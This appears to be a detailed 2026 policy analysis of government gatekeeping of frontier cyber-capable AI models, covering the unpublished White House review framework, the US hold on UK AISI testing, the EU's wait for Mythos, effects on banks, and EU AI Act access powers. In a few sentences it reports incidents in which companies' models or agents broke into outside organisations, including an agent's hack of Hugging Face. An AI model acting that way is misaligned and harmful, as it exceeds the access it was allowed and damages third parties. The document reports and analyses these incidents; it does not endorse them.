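By mid-July the reports went further. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House denied that it approves releases. OpenAI's statement, the best evidence on the point, supports something between the two accounts. It confirms that the government asked for the limited preview and knew who was in it, but not that officials chose the participants. The denial is accurate in the sense that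 no law required OpenAI to wait, although the company had just seen what happened to a competitor. But when a company delays a launch on request and goes ahead once officials are satisfied, the request has much the same effect as a refusal of permission.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. An official confirmed that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. They had no plans to let anyone else read it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

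Some of the framework's contents have nevertheless come out. It reportedly applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. It refers to the "state of the art" without clearly defining it. Several government offices take part in a review, and the framework calls for high-security storage with logs. Companies could read the final text but not take a copy, so their lawyers and engineers presumably have to apply it from memory and notes.

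Limiting the scheme to closed models is odd on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after release, as the Fable episode showed, so early access would be most useful for open models, where neither is possible. A practical explanation is that a voluntary scheme can reach only developers willing to cooperate with Washington, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are unlikely to volunteer. The exemption is harder to justify for American developers that publish weights.

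The missing definition of "state of the art" could matter just as much. If the term means close to the best model available, the threshold rises as better models are released, and a model covered in August might escape review by December even though it is just as dangerous. If it means a fixed score on the classified benchmarks, more developers will reach that score each year as the technology spreads. The order refers to a threshold of cyber capability, which fits a fixed score better. A developer who can see neither the definition nor the benchmarks has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

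According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. No public version appears to have been released by early December.

### The British hold and its reversal

The uncertainty about foreign governments had already affected Britain. At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It wrote that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. AISI did not receive the model. Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release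 evaluations of an Anthropic model.

The British government played down the omission in public. When asked about it, the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". That same week, according to Jones, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, which the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Meanwhile, ENISA was testing the older Mythos 5. At that point, the problem could reasonably have seemed temporary and limited to AISI and one company.

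On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, while both companies declined to comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

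A senior US official gave Politico two reasons, which Stan quotes. One was that US systems had to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The other was that the developers are "American companies" and that the administration had treated each new frontier model the same way.

The claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with the record. AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April, helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch, and tested Astra in September. These cases fit the official's account only if American testers had finished first each time. That is possible, because a developer could give a model to the US government for three weeks, then to AISI for two, and still release it on time. But the companies had little reason to keep AISI waiting longer than US testing required. Anthropic had also already given Mythos 5.1 to a set of American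 organisations while AISI still had no access, so AISI had missed its chance to test the model before anyone outside government used it.

The security reason is stronger. A model that finds thousands of software flaws will find some in American government software, and it makes sense to patch those before more people get access to the model. But AISI is part of a close ally's government and its staff are used to handling unreleased models, so it seems a much smaller risk than the commercial partners. The hold also had a drawback for the United States, because the Commerce Department had restricted Fable and Mythos out of concern that their safeguards could fail, and AISI was one of the few teams with long experience of attacking those safeguards.

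The administration reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), Britain was by then preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI.

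Anthropic's decision not to supply Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal were about five weeks apart, longer than the maximum review period in the executive order. The reversal meant that companies could again invite AISI to test their models, but it gave AISI no firmer claim to a model than before. The reversal became public through a newspaper report about a request that the White House had never published. Two days later, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents sharing with other governments. AISI now needs the developer's consent and, in practice, no objection from the US government, and it has no published rule for predicting whether it will get either.

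### The dispute over secrecy and the first look

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Realistic tests of hacking ability could draw on methods that American agencies use or fear, and publishing the tests would help adversaries. A developer who knew the exact threshold might also train a model to score just below it. Even a list of trusted partners could help attackers choose targets, as Glasswing's members had feared.

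The government could publish its rules of procedure for reviews without telling an attacker anything useful. The rules would state which offices conduct a review, how long each stage may take, what a trusted partner must show, and how a developer can contest a decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish at least some conditions for access to their restricted models. The White House has disclosed less about its part in choosing recipients than the companies have about theirs, even though the companies were criticized as private firms making a public decision in secret.

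In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House argues for a national first look because new cyber capabilities require coordinated action by the government and the private sector. Government involvement has real advantages over leaving the list to developers. The government runs systems whose failure could harm the whole country, and it can warn operators that no AI company would think to contact. Unlike Anthropic or OpenAI, it is also answerable to voters for its choices.

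However, a government has its own interests. Its intelligence agencies want to use the models, and its officials may want to reward friends. Under joint selection of partners, officials help decide which firms receive a commercially valuable product before their competitors, although the fact sheet states that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

The Center for American Progress argues that the order, the export controls and the GPT-5.6 delay together amount to licensing without a law. In its hypothetical examples of abuse, the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could also block one company's model while approving a competitor's, or demand politically convenient answers from a model as a condition of release. The think tank gives no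 evidence that any of this has happened, and it concedes that another administration might have acted as this one did over Mythos. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, though, because the public would have little way to learn of such abuses while the rules and decisions stay secret.

Opposition to the secrecy comes from more than one political camp. More than 25 groups objected jointly, and so did the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and is generally suspicious of regulation. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related objection that people should not have to accept the outputs of AI systems on "institutional faith" instead of evidence they can verify. When the review is secret, people have to trust both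 the developer and the government that tested its model.

Many of the critics want clearer powers, not simply fewer. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president an explicit, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This would formalize a power the administration has already used once. Developers would probably lose less from such a law than it seems, since they would receive written reasons for a restriction and could challenge them in court. The law's main weakness is speed, because a dangerous capability can spread during litigation. Having restrictions take effect immediately and go to a court within days would deal with most of that problem.

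The administration changed direction in the autumn. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed at the end of September. On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to put the accord into practice (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Five days later the force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a firmer demand than anything in the June order. Its head, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may also allow the industry to set up its own organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). If that organisation also took over the criteria for early access,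 the leading developers would again write the rules for who receives their models, but this time jointly and with the government's approval.

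## What exclusion does to regulators, banks and smaller developers

The European Union asked for access to an Anthropic model throughout the spring and summer of 2026. For part of that time, the US government forbade Anthropic to share the model with foreigners. Supervisors told banks outside the United States to prepare for attacks that used the model, though neither the banks nor the supervisors could try it. Smaller AI developers could not read the federal rules that might apply to their own models.

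### The EU's 156-day wait

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By 11 May the European Commission had met the company four or five times without getting the model, as Schaefer reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for it in person. Over the following weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (1 June 2026). On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it.

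The confirmation came 156 days after the announcement and about 101 days after the offer. Both figures slightly overstate the wait, since ENISA had already started testing by then. ENISA also received Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, so the 156-day figure is the wait for any model of that class.

| Period in 2026 | Days | ENISA's position | Known obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 1 June | 55 | No offer | Anthropic's choice of partners; White House opposition to wider access |
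| 1 to 12 June | 11 | An offer without agreed terms | Secure access on the EU side; Anthropic's reach into EU systems |
| 12 to 30 June | 18 | Access forbidden | US export directive |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | Still waiting | Terms of access; Mythos 5 limited to approved US organisations |

Anthropic is at least partly responsible for the first 55 days. Washington opposed wider access on security grounds, but Anthropic had already picked Britain's AISI as a tester. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, thought Anthropic might want to use only the best external testers and limit leaks and bureaucracy. He called the EU AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI.

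After Anthropic offered access to Mythos, the EU still had to set up a framework for using the model securely, a source told Pisonero Hernández for *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The two sides were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. It is reasonable for a security agency to settle this first, because using a model to scan an institution's code sends much of that code to the developer's servers.

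The export directive of 12 June then stopped all of this. Reports differ on what ENISA lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it among the bodies that the order cut off. But MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports the Commission's statement on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had not yet turned into "effective access". The Commission's version is more reliable because it was a party to the talks, and it means that ENISA lost the offer before it had used the model. Brussels raised the matter with the White House. Downing Street asked for an exemption and was told that there was "zero chance".

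The directive accounts for only 18 of the 101 days after the offer. The longest delay, 72 days, came after the US government lifted the directive, and Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* notes that the reason is unknown. Washington probably still had some influence, since Anthropic was coordinating with the US government in early July on extending Mythos to international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic and the EU were also still arguing about the nature and scope of access. People outside the talks cannot tell how much of the delay each cause explains.

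OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached ENISA much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. However, the model was already public by then, so this was not pre-release access. A fairer comparison is GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model that ENISA had received earlier, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. That suggests the EU's security arrangements did not make access impossible, though OpenAI's terms may have been easier to meet.

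ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing, so outsiders cannot tell how much its results will reveal about the model's full abilities. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre planned to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. The Commission and ENISA also promised a blueprint by then for how AI providers can give EU organisations access, Linklaters reported.

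### Banks and their supervisors

In April, Joachim Nagel of the Bundesbank called for all relevant institutions to have Mythos because he was worried about competition. A week later, Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, told Reuters that banks understood the threat but without the model could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". Six weeks before the export directive, Theurer already wanted European authorities to make an official request to Anthropic, "or rather the United States", as Canepa reported in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*.

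The gap Theurer described is specific to each bank. Suppose a bank's scanners list 3,000 minor flaws in its systems. News reports that Mythos is good at combining minor flaws into a serious attack do not show the bank which four of its own flaws fit together. Nobody else will look for that combination, because much of the code exists only inside the bank.

In Britain, AISI had tested Mythos but the banks had not. In late May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis and that the process seemed "somewhat caught up" with the US administration. He could not explain why the process differed between AI companies, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. Bailey also argued against purely national solutions, because a country that protects its own banks remains exposed through foreign banks connected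 to them. Around the start of June, The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* mentioned that UK financial institutions had recently gained access. If so, they probably had it for only a week or two before the directive.

The European Central Bank (ECB) had the hardest position to defend, because it had to give banks orders about a tool it knew only second-hand. In an interview published on 13 May as the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, called Mythos a "game-changer", though he said this was the ECB's "current understanding". He said that no euro-area bank had access, but that this was "not an excuse for inaction". Two weeks later the ECB told banks to assume that attackers would have comparable tools whether or not the banks did, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks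 to tighten cyber-security*.

The formal instruction followed on 7 July, in a letter to the chief executives of the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. Euro-area banks were still excluded from the restricted models that day, as Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reported. Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, told the banks to repair weaknesses that inspectors had already found, including those from the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. They also had to speed up patching, protect internet-facing systems, and check that their suppliers could keep pace. To free staff for this work, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September to February 2027.

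Almost none of these instructions require detailed knowledge of Mythos, and Buch wrote that the threat was not "tied to any single tool". A bank with unrepaired findings from 2024 can start with those, without access to a frontier model. The ECB's lack of access matters more when it has to judge banks' responses. If a bank promises to repair critical flaws within five days, the ECB must decide whether that is fast enough. The answer depends on how quickly such a model can build a working attack on that kind of system, a figure the ECB must for now get from someone else.

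The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the EU financial system as a whole, was more worried about uneven access than about delay. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) cautions that giving the models only to certain types of institution or certain countries would fragment the EU's single market in finance. This is a good argument against a deal that gives Mythos only to, say, the ten largest euro-area banks. But equal access would not make banks equally safe, since small banks that buy their systems from outside providers could do little with the model.

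### Smaller and open-model developers

A small American company that builds its own closed model has no clear way to know whether the federal review applies to it. Officials took the leading developers through the unpublished framework, but a start-up that was not briefed has to rely on press reports. It can ask the government, which means revealing its plans to officials, or it can weaken the model's coding skills as a precaution, or release the model without knowing whether the review applies.

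The review is voluntary and free, but a wait of up to 30 days costs a small company proportionally far more than a large one. A developer that spends $3 million a month, with $36 million in the bank and nothing to sell until its first model comes out, would use up a twelfth of its money during a month's delay. A large developer keeps earning from its older models during that month, and its lawyers and security staff already know the officials.

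A sudden restriction would be worse. When the June directive led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, the company could still sell other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. A company with a single product would have earned nothing for 18 days and might have lost some customers for good. These costs are inferences from how the rules work, since no small developer appears to have publicly reported such a loss. Investors will make the same inferences, however, and Chatham House considers unpredictable US policy bad for investors.

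The framework reportedly leaves out developers who publish their weights, so they avoid the delay. But if the government later applied a rule like the June directive to an open model, the developer could not comply, because it cannot recall copies that foreigners have already downloaded. CEPS notes that the EU AI Act's partial exemption for open-source models ends once a model counts as a systemic risk. Open developers therefore have to guess before release how two governments will classify their model, and they cannot recall it if they guess wrong.

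Exclusion has also helped at least one smaller developer. The French bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with the Paris company Mistral while European banks waited for Mythos. After the June cut-off, French leaders called for faster support for Mistral. Its models were well behind the American ones, so the bank was partly paying for a supplier that the US government could not cut off. Other customers outside the United States may make the same choice, particularly for work that cannot be interrupted for three weeks.

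### Did exclusion leave systems exposed?

The best evidence that exclusion did harm comes from the banks that had access. In May, large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, according to a Reuters report cited by Insurance Journal (2026). European banks run similar software and equally old systems, so they very likely had comparable weaknesses and fewer ways to find them.

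But many of the flaws that Mythos found were in widely used software. Glasswing partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and when a partner such as Microsoft repairs its product, a savings bank in Spain can install the same patch as JPMorganChase. From mid-May partners could also share their findings with regulators and other companies if they chose to, so The Next Web overstated the problem when it complained in June that no European institution could see the findings.

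Elderson pointed out that patches have a drawback, because a model like Mythos can study a patch, work out which flaw it repairs and produce an attack on unpatched systems within hours rather than weeks. Each patch therefore protects the banks that install it at once but increases the danger for those that wait for their monthly maintenance window. Giving the slower banks access to Mythos would not have solved this, because they already had the patch and had not installed it.

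No vendor will repair the code that banks wrote for themselves, so exclusion probably did most of its harm there. That harm probably fell mainly on large banks, which have the most code of this kind but are also best able to pay for other ways of testing it.

The harm also depends on whether attackers had a comparable tool, and few did in the spring. Anthropic's restriction kept Mythos from European banks, but also from most of the criminals who might have attacked them. In late May, The Next Web found no public report of anyone using Mythos against a European institution. Nagel, Theurer and Bailey complained about what banks could not test, but none of them named a break-in that access would have prevented. The ESRB expects attackers to obtain similar models eventually through leaks, theft, their own development or open release. Each month of exclusion is therefore riskier than the last,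 and a five-month wait for the most capable model would be considerably more dangerous now than it was in April.

Some of the reassurance from the spring deserves little weight. On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England said the financial sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This was two weeks after Mythos was announced and a month before Bailey said that British banks still had no access. By mid-May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority had jointly warned that frontier models could already outdo a skilled practitioner in cyber work, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Some security experts raised a fairer objection, telling Reuters that fears of unlimited hacking were overstated, but banks that patch slowly could still face a serious risk.

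A proper test would count the serious flaws still open after six months at banks that had Mythos and at similar banks that did not. No regulator appears to have published such a test. The ECB could produce something close to the European half, because it planned to compare all the action plans due from banks by 31 October and share its conclusions with them.

### What a supervisor can do without the model

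The easiest substitute for testing a model directly is to use another organisation's results. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) takes its main measurements from AISI, which runs models through "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Models from late 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the newest could finish every step on the same budget. Bailey also cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 to Parliament in July, in the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*.

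Results like these are enough to justify an order to 110 banks, but they do not show whether a particular bank's monitoring would notice the attack at step five or at step thirty. Relying on AISI also leaves financial authorities exposed to interruptions in its testing. During Washington's hold on that testing in September, every financial authority that uses AISI's figures risked losing them.

A supervisor can also learn about the model from firms that have it. Elderson suggested watching how banks with access change their priorities. The ECB can also question a bank with access, since it directly supervises the Frankfurt subsidiary of JPMorganChase, which is free to show regulators what it found. It could ask how many serious flaws the bank has found with Mythos, how many of them its older tools had missed, and how long each took to repair. A supervisor could ask every bank the last question,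 with or without Mythos, and compare the answers.

Supervisors could also test the nearest public model. Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, has been available worldwide since 1 July. With a bank's consent, a supervisor could run it against a copy of one of the bank's systems. If the model finds a way in, any attacker with an account can do the same, and the bank has to act. A failed attempt is much less informative, because safeguards may have blocked it and the restricted version might still succeed. Open models are also useful for this test, and no foreign government can withdraw them partway through.

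Finally, supervisors can insist on defences that work even if the supervisors have misjudged the model. Buch's letter advises banks to assume that attackers will get through the outer defences. Banks should therefore divide their networks so that one break-in does not open everything, give each user as few permissions as possible, and rehearse for attacks through previously unknown flaws. According to UK Finance, the banking trade body, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, its schemes for testing financial firms with simulated attacks. The Bank wants to emphasise disruption that hits many firms at once and leaves them little time to respond. Tests at a single bank can easily miss that danger, because they are run as if its suppliers and competitors were still working normally.

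The ESRB warns that these demands can conflict. Banks test patches before installing them because a faulty patch can take down a payment system. If many urgent patches arrive at once, banks may have to choose between leaving a known flaw open and shortening the test. If a supervisor orders faster patching, banks will have fewer open flaws but more outages. The supervisor should therefore tell banks in advance how much extra downtime it will accept. Otherwise, they will keep patching at the old speed to avoid blame for outages.

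## By what right a regulator can obtain a model

A regulator can obtain a model for its own testing if the law obliges the developer to provide it or if the developer agrees to. Among the main regimes in Europe and the United States, only the EU's AI Act lets a public authority order a developer to open a general-purpose model for testing and fine it for refusing. The other regimes depend on the developer's consent or give regulators only documents about the model. The EU's power still has a serious gap, because it may not cover a model that the developer has not yet released in Europe.

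### The EU's power to demand a model

Article 55 of the AI Act puts duties on a model's provider, meaning the company that develops the model and markets it under its own name. It does not give the Commission the power to evaluate models, although some press reports say it does. The text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must test such a model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the model secure.

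*Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the EU AI Act set out the European Commission's powers. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. A recent amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the documents it must already keep and any further information needed to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers.

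Article 92 sets stricter conditions for getting the model itself. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate a model either to check compliance, if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The second ground applies particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but it requires neither an alert nor an earlier request for information. The AI Office could therefore ask for the model straight away if it had an urgent concern about a dangerous capability.

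Article 92 describes the access only briefly, and the details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect. A decision requesting access can cover the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model and everything the provider's employees can access. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. It may appoint outside experts, but it must take into account any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. That could count against private evaluators such as Apollo Research, which have gained much of their expertise by working with developers.

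Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if the AI Office has evaluated the model under Article 92 and the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model without such an evaluation, as long as the measure is "necessary and appropriate". A recall, the harshest measure, is therefore formally easier to order than a reduction in risk, though a court would surely expect strong evidence for it.

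The European Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the AI Act lists refusal of access among the offences that carry this maximum. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the official text of the article contains no such limit. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with sales of €40 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €1.2 billion, while one with sales of €50 million risks up to €15 million, or 30% of a year's revenue. The Commission must show that the refusal was intentional or negligent and give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

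The Commission has started by requesting documents. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the AI Office had also asked about external evaluation.

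Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic with incidents in the summer, when the companies' models broke into outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). If the Office also finds the formal answers insufficient, it will meet Article 92's first condition for demanding the models. No such demand appears to be public.

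### Whether a restricted model is on the EU market

These powers help only if the Act applies to the model. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider first makes a model available on the EU market. That includes any supply for use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. The definition does not require a public release, so a contract with one bank in Madrid would probably be enough. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

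Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider estimates the computing power needed to train a model before the main training run starts. If the estimate passes the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification need contain little more than the estimate and the method behind it. The AI Office may therefore know for months that a model is coming without having a clear right to test it.

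Suppose a US developer finishes a model in January and uses it only in California, to help write the code for its successor. The AI Office's case for obtaining the model is weakest in this situation, because the company has supplied nothing in the EU and Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

In February the developer's engineers in Dublin start using the model in an internal coding tool. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act probably applies at that point. The Act covers AI systems that a provider supplies for its "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into such a system and put the system into service.

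The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect anyone's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", in the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) concludes that the exception can never apply to such models. The weak point of this argument is that it relies on a recital. Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, mentions putting systems into service, but for models it mentions only placing them on the market. Under EU case law, a recital can help explain an article but cannot override it.

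The developer might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This is unlikely to work because, as Pistillo points out, the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and a general-purpose model that the company also hopes to sell can hardly have science as its only purpose.

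In March the developer gives the model to 40 American companies. It is now a commercial product, though still not on the EU market. The Act also covers systems outside the EU if their output is used inside it. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS considered it unclear whether this includes a model blocked in Europe but used to hack software there. CMS thought in April that Anthropic could probably rely on the testing exemption for Mythos if it had to. That reading seems too generous to Anthropic, since the partners were repairing software in daily use and would pay for the model once their credits ran out.

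In April the developer adds one French company to its list. On the plain wording of the Act, the model is now on the EU market and the Commission's powers apply in full. A developer that wants to avoid those powers therefore has a reason to keep Europeans off its list. No developer has publicly given this reason, but its lawyers would almost certainly notice it. It is less clear whether the Act treats free access for a public body such as ENISA the same way, because such access is not obviously commercial.

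The AI Office may have a better argument for obtaining restricted models that have a public counterpart. In its guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. If a company sells a version with strong safeguards in Europe and reserves a more permissive one for selected Americans, the Commission could argue that the model is already on the EU market and ask for the permissive version too. This argument would cover Mythos 5 if it shares a pre-training run with Fable 5, which has been on general sale since July. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers or the Court of Justice, so a developer could challenge this reading.

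Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the guidelines are right, this is true of a new version of a model already on sale. The Act gives much less support for evaluating an entirely new model before release, and Article 92 doesn't mention release. The implementing regulation adds one power that clearly applies before release. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach of the Act. It would need to identify a duty that the provider can break before launch, such as the duty to notify. The measure would block the launch, but it wouldn't give anyone the model to test.

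Lawyers disagree about how far the Act extends. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers reach when models escape from controlled tests. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an OpenAI agent's hack of the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that similar incidents in future may not be.

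The Commission has sounded more confident than the Act's text justifies. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. The Commission's powers may depend on which versions were available there.

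EU legislators could close much of the gap by letting the AI Office ask to test a model once its provider has told the Commission that the model will pass the threshold, whatever the launch date. This would not help with a developer that does not plan to release its model in Europe and so sees no reason to notify.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Most leading developers have accepted further commitments by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has not. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing, selling or using it only if they judge those risks acceptable. Regnier told reporters in April that these risks include those from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to ICT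 Business' *Anthropic and EC Discuss AI Models*. On his view, the Code covers models that may fall outside the Act.

The Code is also more specific about outside testing, which Article 55 does not expressly require. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 working days counts as such a search. After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They must also send the AI Office any available reports from the evaluators, or explain why no outsider took part.

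These commitments give the AI Office more documentation, but a developer could honour all of them without giving officials access to the model. The developer also chooses the evaluators. Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence under Article 101, but a company outside the Code has to prove its compliance in another way, and Christoph notes that it can expect more requests for information.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still largely decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. A supervisor that only reads their reports will tend to judge developers by the developers' own definitions. The supervisor should therefore ask under Article 91 why the developer stopped testing when it did, as well as what the tests found.

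### Britain and the United States

AISI has no legal power to obtain a model and depends on agreements with developers. A developer that refuses faces embarrassment and a worse relationship with the British government, but no penalty. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but AISI evidently had no such law to use when it lost early access to Anthropic's newest model in September 2026. Anyone relying on the British position should check the status of any bill and whether it would let AISI demand a model. A law that only made the institute permanent would protect its budget and staff without securing its access to models.

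California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 explicitly covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, so California has a clearer claim to information about an unreleased model than the EU does. But the state receives assessments of the model and has no right to run it. CMS called the maximum fine of $1 million per violation "hardly a major disincentive".

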